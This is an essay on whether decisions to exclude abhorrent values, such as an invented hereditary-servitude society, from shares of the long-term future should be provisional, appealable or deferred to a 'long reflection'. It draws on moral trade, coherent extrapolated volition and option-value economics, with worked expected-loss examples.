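# Should judgments about which values to exclude be provisional, or wait for longer moral reflection?

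## What is an exclusion judgment, and what makes one revisable?

An exclusion judgment is a decision that a set of values shall receive no share of future resources, or no say in how people divide them. A share means the resources, territory or influence that a group may use according to its own values. Such judgments come up in moral and political philosophy about the very long-term future, when people might settle other planets and eventually other galaxies. People disagree deeply about what would be worth building there. If no single view wins outright, the holders of rival views may divide the resources among themselves, and they will then have to decide whether every view gets a share, including views that most people find abhorrent.

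Whether a refusal should be final is a separate question from whether it is right today. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-term future, MacAskill (2025) argues that people should act as though they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that committing now to one particular vision would be a great mistake. Ruling out one vision forever is a much smaller commitment, since it leaves all the others open, but people would still be making it with the same limited knowledge.

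### Trade between rival moral views

Rivals have reason to divide resources rather than fight over them because both can often gain. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the standard form of this idea, defining moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares above all about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will start giving one per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for the deal.

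The parties can even be opponents. Ord also describes Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The gifts would roughly cancel, so they both give to Oxfam instead. The trade works only because the two agree about something else.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies the idea to whole galaxies. Suppose most people want a pleasant and recognisably human society, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. The gains shrink when two groups want the same resources for different ends. Two people who care most about worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.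 Even so, Tomasik (2013) points out in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups competing for power may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight.

### Values that put participation in doubt

A moral trade makes things better only by the standards of the people who make it. Ord acknowledges that outsiders may find the result worse, but thinks such harms are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade enough. That seems plausible for trades about vegetarianism and gun control, but it is less reassuring when one party wants someone else to suffer.

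Some people do hold values of this kind. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes a willingness to make others worse off even when it also makes oneself worse off, which economists study in games where players can burn each other's money. It distinguishes this spite from punishing people who break social norms. The desire to punish can be much more extreme than spite. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11–14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan agreed that, if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish the evil with extreme suffering forever. These respondents also answered "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. Agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort, and few of these people would necessarily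 devote a galaxy's resources to creating a hell. But if the figure is roughly right, a rule against such values would affect a sizeable minority of ordinary people.

Bargaining with such groups creates its own problems. Someone who does not care about animals can threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does, and Forethought notes that the victim of such a threat will probably wish the other party had never been involved, whether or not he gives in. In a milder example from Ord, a person starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. If people with cruel values can always get paid to hold back, others have a reason to acquire such values or pretend to. Greed alone creates less of this problem. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that "pure conquerors", who want power but do not want to torment anyone, would in principle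 be open to moral trade and compromise.

One invented case will serve as the test throughout. A group asks for one per cent of future resources to build a society where servants' children are born into servitude and have no right to leave. The group threatens nobody and will respect everyone else's share. The other parties want to refuse. All the founders have consented, including those who will serve. But most of the people who would be servants do not exist yet, so they have no part in the agreement, and there would be a great many of them in one per cent of several million galaxies.

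### What an exclusion takes away

The others could bar this group from any of five things: holding its view, arguing for it, acting on it, voting in the settlement, and controlling resources. Only barring the group from voting or from controlling resources is an exclusion judgment. Punishing people for believing in inherited servitude, or for arguing for it, would go well beyond refusing them a share and would need its own justification.

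A ban on acting on the view looks milder than an exclusion. The group would get its one per cent, on condition that nobody there inherits servitude. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which examines early bargains over the resources that advanced AI might make available, suggests similar limits, under which people could own resources freely but not use them to build weapons or to do what others regard as major wrongs. How mild the ban is depends on what else the group wants. If its members also care about their language, their religion and their farms, they can still use their share for most of what they value. If they wanted the land only for servitude, they cannot use it according to their own values, and the ban is effectively an exclusion. It therefore also matters that the judgment applies to values and not to people, because a supporter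 of servitude who loses this claim may still have a good claim to resources for something else.

The denials also differ in how they affect later revision. A group without land can still explain why it should have some. If the others forbid the group's view, or forbid anyone to argue for it, later reviewers will hear only one side, and after a few generations there may be nobody left who can explain the other. So people who refuse a share but want to be able to correct a mistake have a reason to leave belief and speech alone, apart from the usual arguments for freedom of thought.

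### Five ways to decide

For a contested claim like this one, the parties have roughly five choices:

1. Permanent exclusion now. They refuse the claim and provide no procedure for reopening it.
2. Provisional exclusion with review. The refusal takes effect at once, and some body has a duty to look at it again, at a fixed time or when certain conditions arise, even if nobody complains.
3. Exclusion open to appeal. The refusal takes effect and stands until somebody with the right to challenge it does so and wins.
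4. Exclusion under a sunset clause. The refusal ends on a set date unless the parties renew it.
5. Deferral. They leave the question undecided until later, and some default rule applies in the meantime.

These devices differ largely in what happens if nobody acts. Under a right of appeal, the exclusion stays in place unless someone challenges it, which is bad for a group too weak or scattered to bring a case. A sunset clause ends the exclusion unless it is renewed, so the people who want to keep servitude out must win the argument again each time. A duty of review falls between these two, and its effect depends largely on whether the exclusion stands when the reviewers fail to agree. The devices can also be combined, so an exclusion might lapse after fifty years and be open to appeal before then.

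Bargains in general can carry similar terms. Forethought's essay on early agreements discusses expiry dates, staged renegotiation, and clauses that void a deal if a party turns out to have seriously misjudged it. It also warns that as a fixed term nears its end, both sides may race to be in the stronger position when it expires. The servitude group and its opponents would have the same incentive as a sunset date approached.

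### Deferral needs a default

Putting off the decision is less neutral than it can look, because someone has to hold the one per cent in the meantime. The group may use it, the others may keep it from the group, or a trustee may hold it for whoever turns out to be entitled.

In his account of bargaining, Ord scores each possible outcome by how good it is on each party's moral view. The default is the outcome if the parties make no deal, and neither party will freely accept anything it thinks is worse than that. In the servitude case, using invented scores out of ten, granting the request is worth 10 to the group and 0 to the others, and refusing it is worth 0 to the group and 10 to the others. A compromise, in which the group gets its resources but every child there grows up free, is worth 4 to the group and 7 to the others.

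If the default is refusal, the others lose three points by accepting the compromise, so they turn it down. If by default the group already has the resources, the group loses six points by accepting, so it turns the compromise down. But if a trustee holds the one per cent, and this uncertain position is worth 2 to the group and 6 to the others, both sides gain from the compromise and can agree to it. The moral arguments about servitude are the same in all three cases. Side payments, which Ord also considers, might make the compromise acceptable under the first two defaults, but the default would still determine who pays: the group would compensate the others for letting it in under the first, and the others would pay the group for the children's freedom under the second.

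A trust is not neutral either, because a wait of two centuries amounts to a refusal for the group's present members and keeps alive a claim that its opponents consider monstrous. Ord suggests escrow, in which a third party holds money that either side forfeits by breaking a deal. The parties to an escrow know in advance what will release the funds. In a trust for a disputed moral claim, the condition of release is itself in dispute, so the parties would at least have to agree on who decides and by what procedure.

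Waiting also harms everyone else if the parties delay the whole division until they settle the disputed part. Forethought gives the example of two great powers with even odds of taking nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. If each extra unit matters less to a power the more it already has (Forethought uses a logarithmic scale), the gamble is worth only as much to each power as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each 5,000, so both should agree to it before they know who is going to win. Once they know, the winner has little reason to agree. This is an argument for deferring as little as possible, by leaving the contested one per cent for later while the parties settle the rest.

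### What the law permits and what people can still undo

A decision is legally reversible if somebody has the authority to change it, but that often doesn't mean anyone can undo its effects. A clause that lets a council lift the exclusion in a hundred years is easy to write. It does the excluded group little good, though, if by then the others have spent the resources or filled the territory with people who have lived there all their lives.

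*Stratified Utopia* imagines the resources near Earth going to ordinary human values and the distant ones to more exotic values. One premise of the essay is that a first allocation may last because it creates path dependencies that are hard to reverse. The essay is speculative and puts the chance of the whole arrangement at only about five per cent, but the mechanism is familiar. Forethought mentions Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. A court that later found the sales unfair would have had to take the wealth back from people who by then had the means to resist.

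Conversely, a founding charter may describe an exclusion as eternal, but a later generation may ignore the charter unless lock-in has made this impossible. Lock-in is entrenchment so strong that an arrangement will very probably last for an extremely long time.

The same problem is worse if the request is granted. The law could abolish servitude in the new society after fifty years, but nobody could give the servants those years back, and the masters would by then command one per cent of everything. The parties can, however, take steps in advance to make a refusal reversible in practice. Forethought suggests capping the share of anyone's future resources that early deals may commit, at perhaps ten per cent, to limit the loss from a bad decision. The parties could also set aside a reserve to pay the group if a later review finds in its favour, because without one, an exclusion with a review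 clause is revisable mainly in a formal sense.

### The two errors

Wrongful exclusion means denying a share to values that deserve one, and wrongful inclusion means granting a share to values that don't. Both definitions assume some standard of what values deserve, but they don't require objective moral facts. MacAskill suggests that anyone who doubts such facts can read phrases like "the correct view" as referring to the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

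A majority can wrongly exclude a value without hating the minority that holds it. Forethought observes that under majority rule, the majority could ban goods that a minority values highly but that it does not much value itself. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* offers drug law as an analogy. Most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelics, which for a hedonist, who holds that pleasure is what makes life good, are arguably the best goods that money can buy. Even if the drug laws are wise, the analogy illustrates how a ban adopted for respectable reasons may remove something of great value without its supporters noticing.

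Inherited servitude is a useful test case because hardly anyone today would worry about wrongly excluding it. If any exclusion should be permanent, this one looks like a good candidate. The likelier mistake is drawing the boundary in the wrong place, which people may do even if they are right about servitude. They have to decide whether the rule covers a religious order that binds members' children to its service, a caste of hereditary priests who enjoy their position, or digital minds whose makers design them to want to serve. A rule that is too broad shuts out communities that have done nothing wrong, while one that is too narrow lets a group that wants servitude bring back the same plan under another name.

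## Could the decision be left to a long reflection?

The most ambitious form of deferral is the long reflection, a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out what is valuable before making irreversible decisions. It would leave the question of inherited servitude, along with most other large moral questions, to people with far more time and knowledge. If it worked, the founders of the settlement would only have to keep the question open and hold the disputed one per cent until others had thought it through, without judging the servitude group themselves.

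### From a million years to a month

MacAskill described the idea in two interviews in 2018, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces the main passages. In one, he imagines that humanity first cuts the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Perhaps ten billion people then spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and hold off settling the stars while they do. In the other, the reflection lasts perhaps a million years. Since civilisation might last for billions of years, MacAskill compares 10,000 years to the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career.

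MacAskill's main reason is past moral error. Aristotle was clever and morally serious, yet he accepted slavery because he thought some people could not have good things in life without it. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold equally bad views without noticing. In the servitude case, the example can also count against waiting, because Aristotle's mistake was to tolerate servitude, and the later correction of that mistake is why the founders want to refuse it.

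Other estimates vary widely. The 2019 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years". Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives "centuries (or more)", according to *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) suggests "many centuries", in a passage criticised in Larks's *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022). More recently, in a comment on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said he would ideally allow thousands of years, and that humanity could wait up to millions before losing an appreciable fraction of the future. Most of these figures seem to reflect how much time humanity could spare. Nobody has estimated how long it would take to settle a question like servitude.

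MacAskill wants to fix as little as possible in advance, apart from improvements that are good on almost any moral view, such as better empirical knowledge and more empathy. He also considered skipping the reflection, giving each of ten billion people one ten-billionth of the universe and letting them trade. He thought the result would be pretty good, but worried that if some moral view is correct, many people would miss it. An equal division would exclude no values, so a servitude movement with a hundred million members would own one per cent of the universe. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, instead described people ruling some things impermissible before the long reflection begins, which would put the exclusion before the inquiry that might have tested it.

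In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach an excellent future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. A viatopia has at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He now thinks that with enough machine intelligence the reflection might not take very long in calendar time. He also mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" as a candidate, where many communities pursue their own visions and anyone may leave. Under Nozick's framework, the servitude group could have land but could not stop servants' children from going elsewhere.

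Governments seem very unlikely to commit to 10,000 years of reflection, so Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests starting with a month. The country leading in AI could pause the most advanced development for a month. If its leaders found they needed more time, they could extend the pause by another month, and then by several. Or the country could invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution covering, among other things, the allocation of resources in space. If a month was too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. The process would continue for as long as the participants kept deciding they needed it.

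This requires much less of people at the outset, and the servitude claim could stay on the agenda from one convention to the next. But the people who attend the first month will largely decide who attends the second. Forethought also warns that short periods of entrenchment can grow into long ones in the same way, so a temporary arrangement for the one per cent could easily become permanent.

### Predicting the verdict instead of waiting for it

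Long before those interviews, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a way to defer moral questions without having to wait for a long reflection. He asked what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than people. His answer depends on a distinction between a decision and a volition. For example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B.

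The machine would work out the same thing for humanity, replacing a reflection that might take people thousands of years with a calculation. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would act only where these predicted wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly share them and few strongly oppose them.

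Coherence differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might counter a weak, confused one among 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. That would favour the opponents of servitude, who only want to stop something. But in a note he left in the final text, he moved these rules out of the starting design, because a requirement to compromise is itself very hard to remove later.

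Yudkowsky would count the predicted wishes of everyone alive, and give the programmers' wishes no extra weight. He refuses to count only kind or wise people, because someone would have to define kindness and wisdom, and whoever did so would be taking over the world by proxy. He argues for this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what they would tell an atheistic American Jew who was building the same machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he wouldn't do it. The best advice he might take is to include everyone in the world, and they realise they should take it too.

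That is a good argument against shutting out people one merely disagrees with. Yudkowsky recognises that it is weaker when a policy's victims are not among the people counted. If only 20% of humanity cared about fairness, even after extrapolation, the other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent sentient beings, since the rule would not disadvantage any of the 80%. They might also vote to disenfranchise the 20%. In the servitude case, the future servants have no volition to extrapolate because they don't exist yet.

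Yudkowsky calls this outcome a real possibility but still won't write a bill of rights into the machine. He expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. At most, he would allow a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can approve or stop it but not edit it.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the same proposal, imagines that 90% of humanity would, on reflection, allow people to own artificial sapient beings as slaves. It suggests the following procedure:

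1. The machine works out what everyone alive would want.
2. It works out whether the people who contributed to the project would, on reflection, accept that result. They may say yes or no but may not amend it.
3. If they would not, it repeats the first step, leaving out any part of anyone's judgment that would act unilaterally and without concern for others if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors get another yes or no. If the answer is no again, the machine shuts down safely.

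The third step is an unusual kind of exclusion because it depends on how people would treat others if they had the power to ignore them. Arbital sees a kind of poetic justice in this, because anyone who thinks it acceptable to act unilaterally has no grounds to complain when others do. It is hard to say how the servitude group would fare. The group respects the other founders' shares, but it doesn't ask the servants' children what they want. Whether it shows concern for others depends on whether those children count, which is what the founders already disagree about.

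### Could a reflection start, and could it end?

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that humanity cannot make itself safe first and take the big decisions afterwards. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, and creating either is the sort of decision the reflection was supposed to examine. The same is true of enhancing human intelligence, or extending lifespans so that the participants live to see the result. Stocker also expects defection, because a group that thought it could gain a great deal by being the first to explore the galaxy would have a reason to stop waiting, and the more likely that seemed, the less reason others would have to wait. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this.

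In his comments on Dai's essay, Ord concedes that removing every danger and then reflecting is a simplification. He would deal with the immediate dangers, build good defences and then reflect, delaying only the most radical choices until people could assess each one. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that people will have to make some large decisions early.

How much that matters depends on what a group would be excluded from. A world authority strong enough to prevent nuclear war must decide at the outset who gets a vote in it, so it would probably have to decide early what say the servitude group has in common affairs. The group's claim to distant galaxies could wait, provided that the authority could stop anyone from getting there first.

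In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) thinks the proposal would require far more control than its supporters realise. He argues that most changes that are irreversible in practice come from many small, correlated choices adding up over a few decades. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government much more intrusive than one that only guarded against nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, possibly forever.

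Ord regards this as a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. They want to delay things like superintelligence or humanity's spread through the galaxy. That answers much of the complaint about stagnation, but it does not deal with the veto. Whoever gets to use the disputed one per cent during the wait has a reason to insist that the reflection is not finished. Forethought's short renewable periods avoid an endless reflection, since somebody has to agree to each extension. But they also let people who dislike where the discussion is heading end it early by refusing to renew.

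### Would people reflect well?

Larks, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause might make people worse at thinking. War, commerce and scarcity reward those who understand the world. If these pressures disappear, ideas will spread because they are enjoyable to believe or make the believer look good. Without economic growth, people can gain only at one another's expense, so they will put their effort into moral propaganda for their own claims. Larks concludes that reflection should happen alongside growth and space settlement instead of before them.

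Larks acknowledges that the argument targets a harsh version of the proposal, and Ord's version would leave ordinary economic growth alone. The argument also seems better suited to factual beliefs than to moral ones. Athens and Rome kept slaves for centuries and were rich and powerful for much of that time, so competition did not quickly expose the error. Larks's best answer is that dealing with the physical world teaches people to think carefully, and that they can then apply this skill to moral philosophy. This may be partly right, but the main modern evidence offered is largely an impression that dogma has taken hold more firmly in universities than in private business.

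In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests migration as another way to test values against reality. If people emigrate from one society to another, that is some evidence that the second is better for them. Larks points out that MacAskill also considers limiting countries' populations to stop one culture from conquering the rest, and that such limits could suppress this evidence. The servitude group's rules would suppress it too, because if servants' children may not leave, nobody can learn anything from their staying. A reflection that relied on migration would therefore have to require a right to leave any trial settlement, even if it left everything else open.

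Dai doubts that the problem is a lack of time. He thinks humans are bad at philosophy and bad at judging how bad they are. He also thinks that much of human morality is a contest for status, and that people are easily swayed by flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments. He proposes a long process of correcting these flaws, which may not succeed. Commenting on MacAskill's viatopia essay, he adds that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better. A society that wants better arguments to win would first need a convincing account of how to judge them, and he thinks that would take a breakthrough.

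Ord replied that he sees Dai's correction and his own long reflection as parts of the same thing. He is hopeful because humanity has made dramatic moral progress over some three thousand years, through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, without any formal structure. This record is also Dai's main source of hope, though he finds the progress mysterious. They still disagree about the order of events, because Dai thinks that humanity will not be secure until the correction has largely finished. Until then, flawed people could derail it or end it too early out of overconfidence.

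So a verdict is not much better merely because it comes later. This is still no reason to decide about servitude today, since the people deciding today have all the flaws on Dai's list. And if nobody knows what produced past progress, the founders can't be sure which participants a reflection could do without.

### Who may take part?

If the founders bar the servitude group from the reflection, the remaining participants will all reject inherited servitude at the start and will probably still reject it after thousands of years of discussion. They may be right, but they will have learned little about whether they are, and the decision to bar the group will have determined the result. If the founders admit the group, its members may persuade the others or obstruct them.

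A long reflection is meant to let people persuade each other, so a founder who fears persuasion must think either that there may be a good argument for inherited servitude or that people may fall for a bad one. Only the second is a reason to keep the group out, and Dai's list makes it a serious one. *What We Owe the Future* would discourage lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, especially by people in positions of power. Larks finds this too weak, because people also avoid conclusions that would damage their social standing. In the servitude case, most of that pressure would work against the group, since few people would want to be seen finding merit in its argument. A fair debate would therefore need rules that protect the group as well as restrain it.

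The group's power to obstruct depends on what happens if the participants fail to agree. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in a negotiating model of Nick Bostrom's, in which a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if talks break down. Suppose 1% of participants sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1, a breakdown is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%, slightly worse than getting nothing. The 99% would do better to give the 1% all the resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell.

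The extortion works because failed talks give the 1% a chance of total control. If a trustee kept the disputed resources when talks failed, the same people could still argue and vote but would have much less to threaten with. The servitude group doesn't want to hurt the other founders, so it would have less leverage under either rule. But the founders probably can't write separate rules for it and for worse groups, because they won't always know which kind they are dealing with.

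A middle course is to let the group send speakers, submit evidence and answer its critics, but give it no territory or other resources. The founders would then have to decide whether the group also gets a vote. Without one, it would have no share of the resources and no say in how the others divide them, so the founders would already have made an exclusion judgment. That judgment may be mild and provisional, but the founders should not describe it as leaving the question open. Giving the group a vote but no territory would be closer to true deferral, and majority rule would prevent a small group from blocking everyone else.

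Giving the excluded group a voice but no resources seems a good arrangement over a few decades, since it takes little from the others and lets them hear the case from people who believe it. It looks much less secure over 10,000 years, which Stocker counts as 500 generations. A doctrine that nobody may practise, held by people who own nothing, will probably die out. If it died out because the group's descendants had heard the objections and changed their minds, that would be some evidence that the exclusion was right. But it might also die out because the group could not afford schools. To tell which had happened, the others would have to pay for the group's schools and archives, so the group would need some resources, though only a tiny fraction of what it asked for.

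The future servants would be missing from all these arrangements. Arbital's version counts young children and uncontacted tribes, partly because they will live in the future that the machine shapes. It leaves out animals and the dead because the living can choose to take account of them. A commenter on the page lists several other rules, including one that gives weight to the people who would have existed in future generations, and doubts that any one rule is the natural choice. In the servitude case, the choice of whom to count nearly decides the answer, since the group's living members have all consented and its future servants cannot.

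### What if reflection does not converge?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether people with power, in reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse doubt it. If there are moral facts, the correct view may be too alien to motivate the people who discover it. If there are none, people with different starting points are unlikely to arrive at the same highly specific values. They find it more plausible that some people will converge and then trade with the rest, although threats could undo the gains.

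An exclusion needs much less agreement than this. The founders only have to agree on whether to allow inherited servitude, not on the best possible future. People who would never agree on what to build in a galaxy might still agree on that, though this isn't guaranteed. Agreement looks much less likely on hard cases near the boundary, such as digital minds whose makers design them to want to serve, than on servitude itself.

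In 2018 MacAskill said that if extremely well-informed people with a vast amount of time failed to converge, he would become more doubtful that there is a correct answer. Stocker expects them not to converge, but for a different reason. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in suggesting that some values are worth choosing for their own sake but incompatible, as the political ideals of Athens and Sparta were. A reflection might then end with several good ways to live and no ranking among them. That would be a reason to give shares to more groups, but it would not show that life in a society with inherited servitude was one of the good ways to live.

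Even if there are no moral facts to find, reflection could still correct factual mistakes. The servitude group may believe that children raised to serve are content, and good evidence might show that they are not. Reflection could also expose desires that people would disown if they understood them. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. Some supporters of servitude may turn out to want status or an orderly life, which they could get without owning anyone's children.

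But some members might know all the facts, understand their own motives and still want servitude, while their opponents, equally well informed, still refuse. More reflection would not help, because each side could call the other's preferred outcome wrong only by the standard of its own considered preferences. They would have to bargain, and they could have bargained at the start, possibly on fairer terms, before either side knew which would be stronger.

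The answer might also depend on accidents of the process. A commenter on Dai's essay argues that everything people learn changes how they see what they learn next, so slightly different versions of the same reflection could end in vehement disagreement. A verdict reached after 10,000 years would then be only one of several that people might have reached, and it would have less authority over a minority that rejected it. The commenter considers using the values of 2026 as a reference point, so that people would become suspicious if society moved towards something almost everyone today would hate. But the commenter admits that earlier civilisations with the same idea would have locked in the view that wives should obey their husbands.

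Yudkowsky's rule here is that the machine must not force an answer where none exists. Arbital illustrates this with pizza toppings, which the machine can let people keep disagreeing about. Servitude is harder to leave alone, because the group eventually either gets its land or doesn't. The founders would therefore need to agree, before the reflection began, on what happens to the one per cent if the reflection ends without an answer. They could, for example, choose the compromise in which the group gets its resources but every child there grows up free. Neither side would then lose everything if the reflection failed, and each could still hope to do better by persuading the other.

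## When is waiting better than deciding now?

Moral reflection can be worth waiting for even if it may well fail, because even a modest chance of correcting a mistake is valuable when the mistake would otherwise be permanent. But waiting also has drawbacks, and the disputed values may spread in the meantime. Economists have a standard way to weigh these considerations, which they first developed for decisions about wild land.

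### Option value

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build on a tract of wilderness. It can't get the wilderness back once it builds, but if it waits, it can still build later, when it may know more about what the land is worth. Option value is the extra expected value of keeping a choice open because people may learn something before they have to make it.

The idea comes from two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can itself be a reason to restrict the activity. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, called this the "irreversibility effect". Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that the two papers revealed a flaw in the usual cost-benefit rule, which approves a project whenever its expected benefits exceed its expected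 costs, as if the choice were now or never.

In a simplified version of Traeger's notation, let A be the later payoff from building and B the later payoff from preserving, both uncertain today. The option value of leaving the land alone is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The first term is what people can expect if they will learn the payoffs before choosing, since they can then take the larger one in every case. The second is what they can expect if they will learn nothing and have to pick whichever is larger on average. The first term is never smaller than the second, so a chance to learn the truth never makes things worse, apart from whatever the wait itself costs.

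Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, work through a partly hypothetical example. A wild relative of corn grows in the Mexican state of Jalisco, and breeders might use it to produce corn that regrows every year. Fisher and Hanemann assume only a 25% chance that preserving the land brings any such benefit. The expected future benefit is $763 million from preservation and $3.1 billion from development. Even so, they calculate an option value of $328 million. The government should therefore develop the land only if the immediate benefits of doing so exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million, whereas a planner who ignored the chance to learn would develop it for any gain.

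The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists the conditions under which waiting has this kind of value. People must be uncertain, at least one choice must be irreversible, and waiting must give them a chance to learn. The last condition is the doubtful one for moral questions, since nobody knows how much reflection would teach.

The land model also makes assumptions that may not hold for an exclusion. Fisher and Hanemann assume that what people learn does not depend on whether they build, because botanists learn about the grass by studying it. But people might find out whether an unfamiliar way of life is tolerable only by letting somebody try it. In that case, a small supervised trial could teach them more than a long wait. Fisher and Hanemann also prove their main result only for a choice between full development and none, while the founders of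 a settlement could grant a tenth of what a group asks for.

In the land model, only building is irreversible. The OECD points out that in climate policy, both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Waiting may save money on controls that turn out to be unnecessary, but the planet may warm permanently in the meantime. An exclusion is more like the climate case. A permanent refusal and a grant are both hard to undo, and the group may take the resources for good while the founders are still thinking.

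### Waiting with the question open

An example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the founders think there is a 0.8 probability that a set of values deserves exclusion. That is too low for plain inherited servitude, but it might suit a borderline case such as a caste of hereditary priests who enjoy their position. Wrongly including the values would do 100 units of harm, and wrongly excluding them would do 300.

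If the founders exclude the priests permanently, they are wrong with probability 0.2, so their expected loss is 0.2 × 300 = 60. If they include them, the expected loss is 0.8 × 100 = 80. Exclusion is the better choice today, though not by much. The founders would be indifferent if they were 75% confident that exclusion was right.

Now suppose they can reflect first. Half the time they find the truth and lose nothing. Otherwise they keep their present verdict, which is to exclude, and lose 60 on average. The expected loss therefore falls to 30.

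Traeger's decision rule gives the same result. Under this rule, the founders should exclude the priests now only if the advantage of exclusion over inclusion is larger than the value of learning plus the value of still being able to exclude them later, even without learning anything. The advantage is 20, and the other two values are 30 and 20, so the founders should wait unless the loss from waiting is greater than the difference of 30. The usual rule leaves out the last two values, so it would wrongly have them exclude the priests at once.

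Let d be the cost of the delay, and e the probability that the values entrench themselves before the reflection ends. If they do, they keep their share whatever anyone has learned, and the expected loss is the same as for inclusion, 80. The expected loss from waiting is therefore

d + (1 − e) × 30 + e × 80 = d + 30 + 50e

If delay causes no loss, waiting is better than permanent exclusion as long as e is below 0.6. If delay causes a loss of 10, e must be below 0.4, and if the loss is 30 or more, waiting is never better.

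These limits are generous, but they depend heavily on the starting numbers. If wrongful inclusion also caused a loss of 300, e would have to be below one in seven, even if delay itself caused no loss. The founders' confidence matters even more. Suppose they are 99% sure that inherited servitude should be excluded, and the original losses still apply. Permanent exclusion has an expected loss of only 3, and waiting can reduce that by at most 1.5. Since entrenchment would bring an expected loss of 99, waiting is worthwhile only if e is below about 1.5%, even if delay itself causes no loss.

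So the case for leaving a question open is strongest when the founders are close to undecided. It is very weak for servitude itself, unless they can make entrenchment nearly impossible. The OECD describes a similar finding by Bulte and colleagues on tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. People dividing the future would likewise do well to spend much of their effort working out how bad each error would be.

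### Excluding provisionally

The founders could also refuse the share now and review the refusal later. Let k be the interim cost. It includes the expense of the review and of keeping resources in reserve, and what the group loses during the wait if the reviewers eventually find in its favour. Let s be the probability that the exclusion becomes irreversible before the review, perhaps because the others have used up the reserve. The expected loss is then 60 instead of 30, which gives

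k + (1 − s) × 30 + s × 60 = k + 30 + 30s

The table compares all four choices, using an example where the costs d and k are both 5 and the probabilities e and s are both 0.2.

| Choice | Expected loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion | 60 | 60 |
| Inclusion | 80 | 80 |
| Waiting with the question open | d + 30 + 50e | 45 |
| Provisional exclusion | k + 30 + 30s | 41 |

Provisional exclusion is better than permanent exclusion whenever k + 30s is less than 30. If the interim loss k is zero, this holds unless the exclusion is certain to become irreversible. Provisional exclusion is better than open waiting whenever k + 30s is less than d + 50e. If the interim losses k and d are equal, this holds as long as s is less than five thirds of e. The limit on s is higher than e because the founders think exclusion is probably right, so getting stuck with it is less bad in expectation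 than getting stuck with inclusion.

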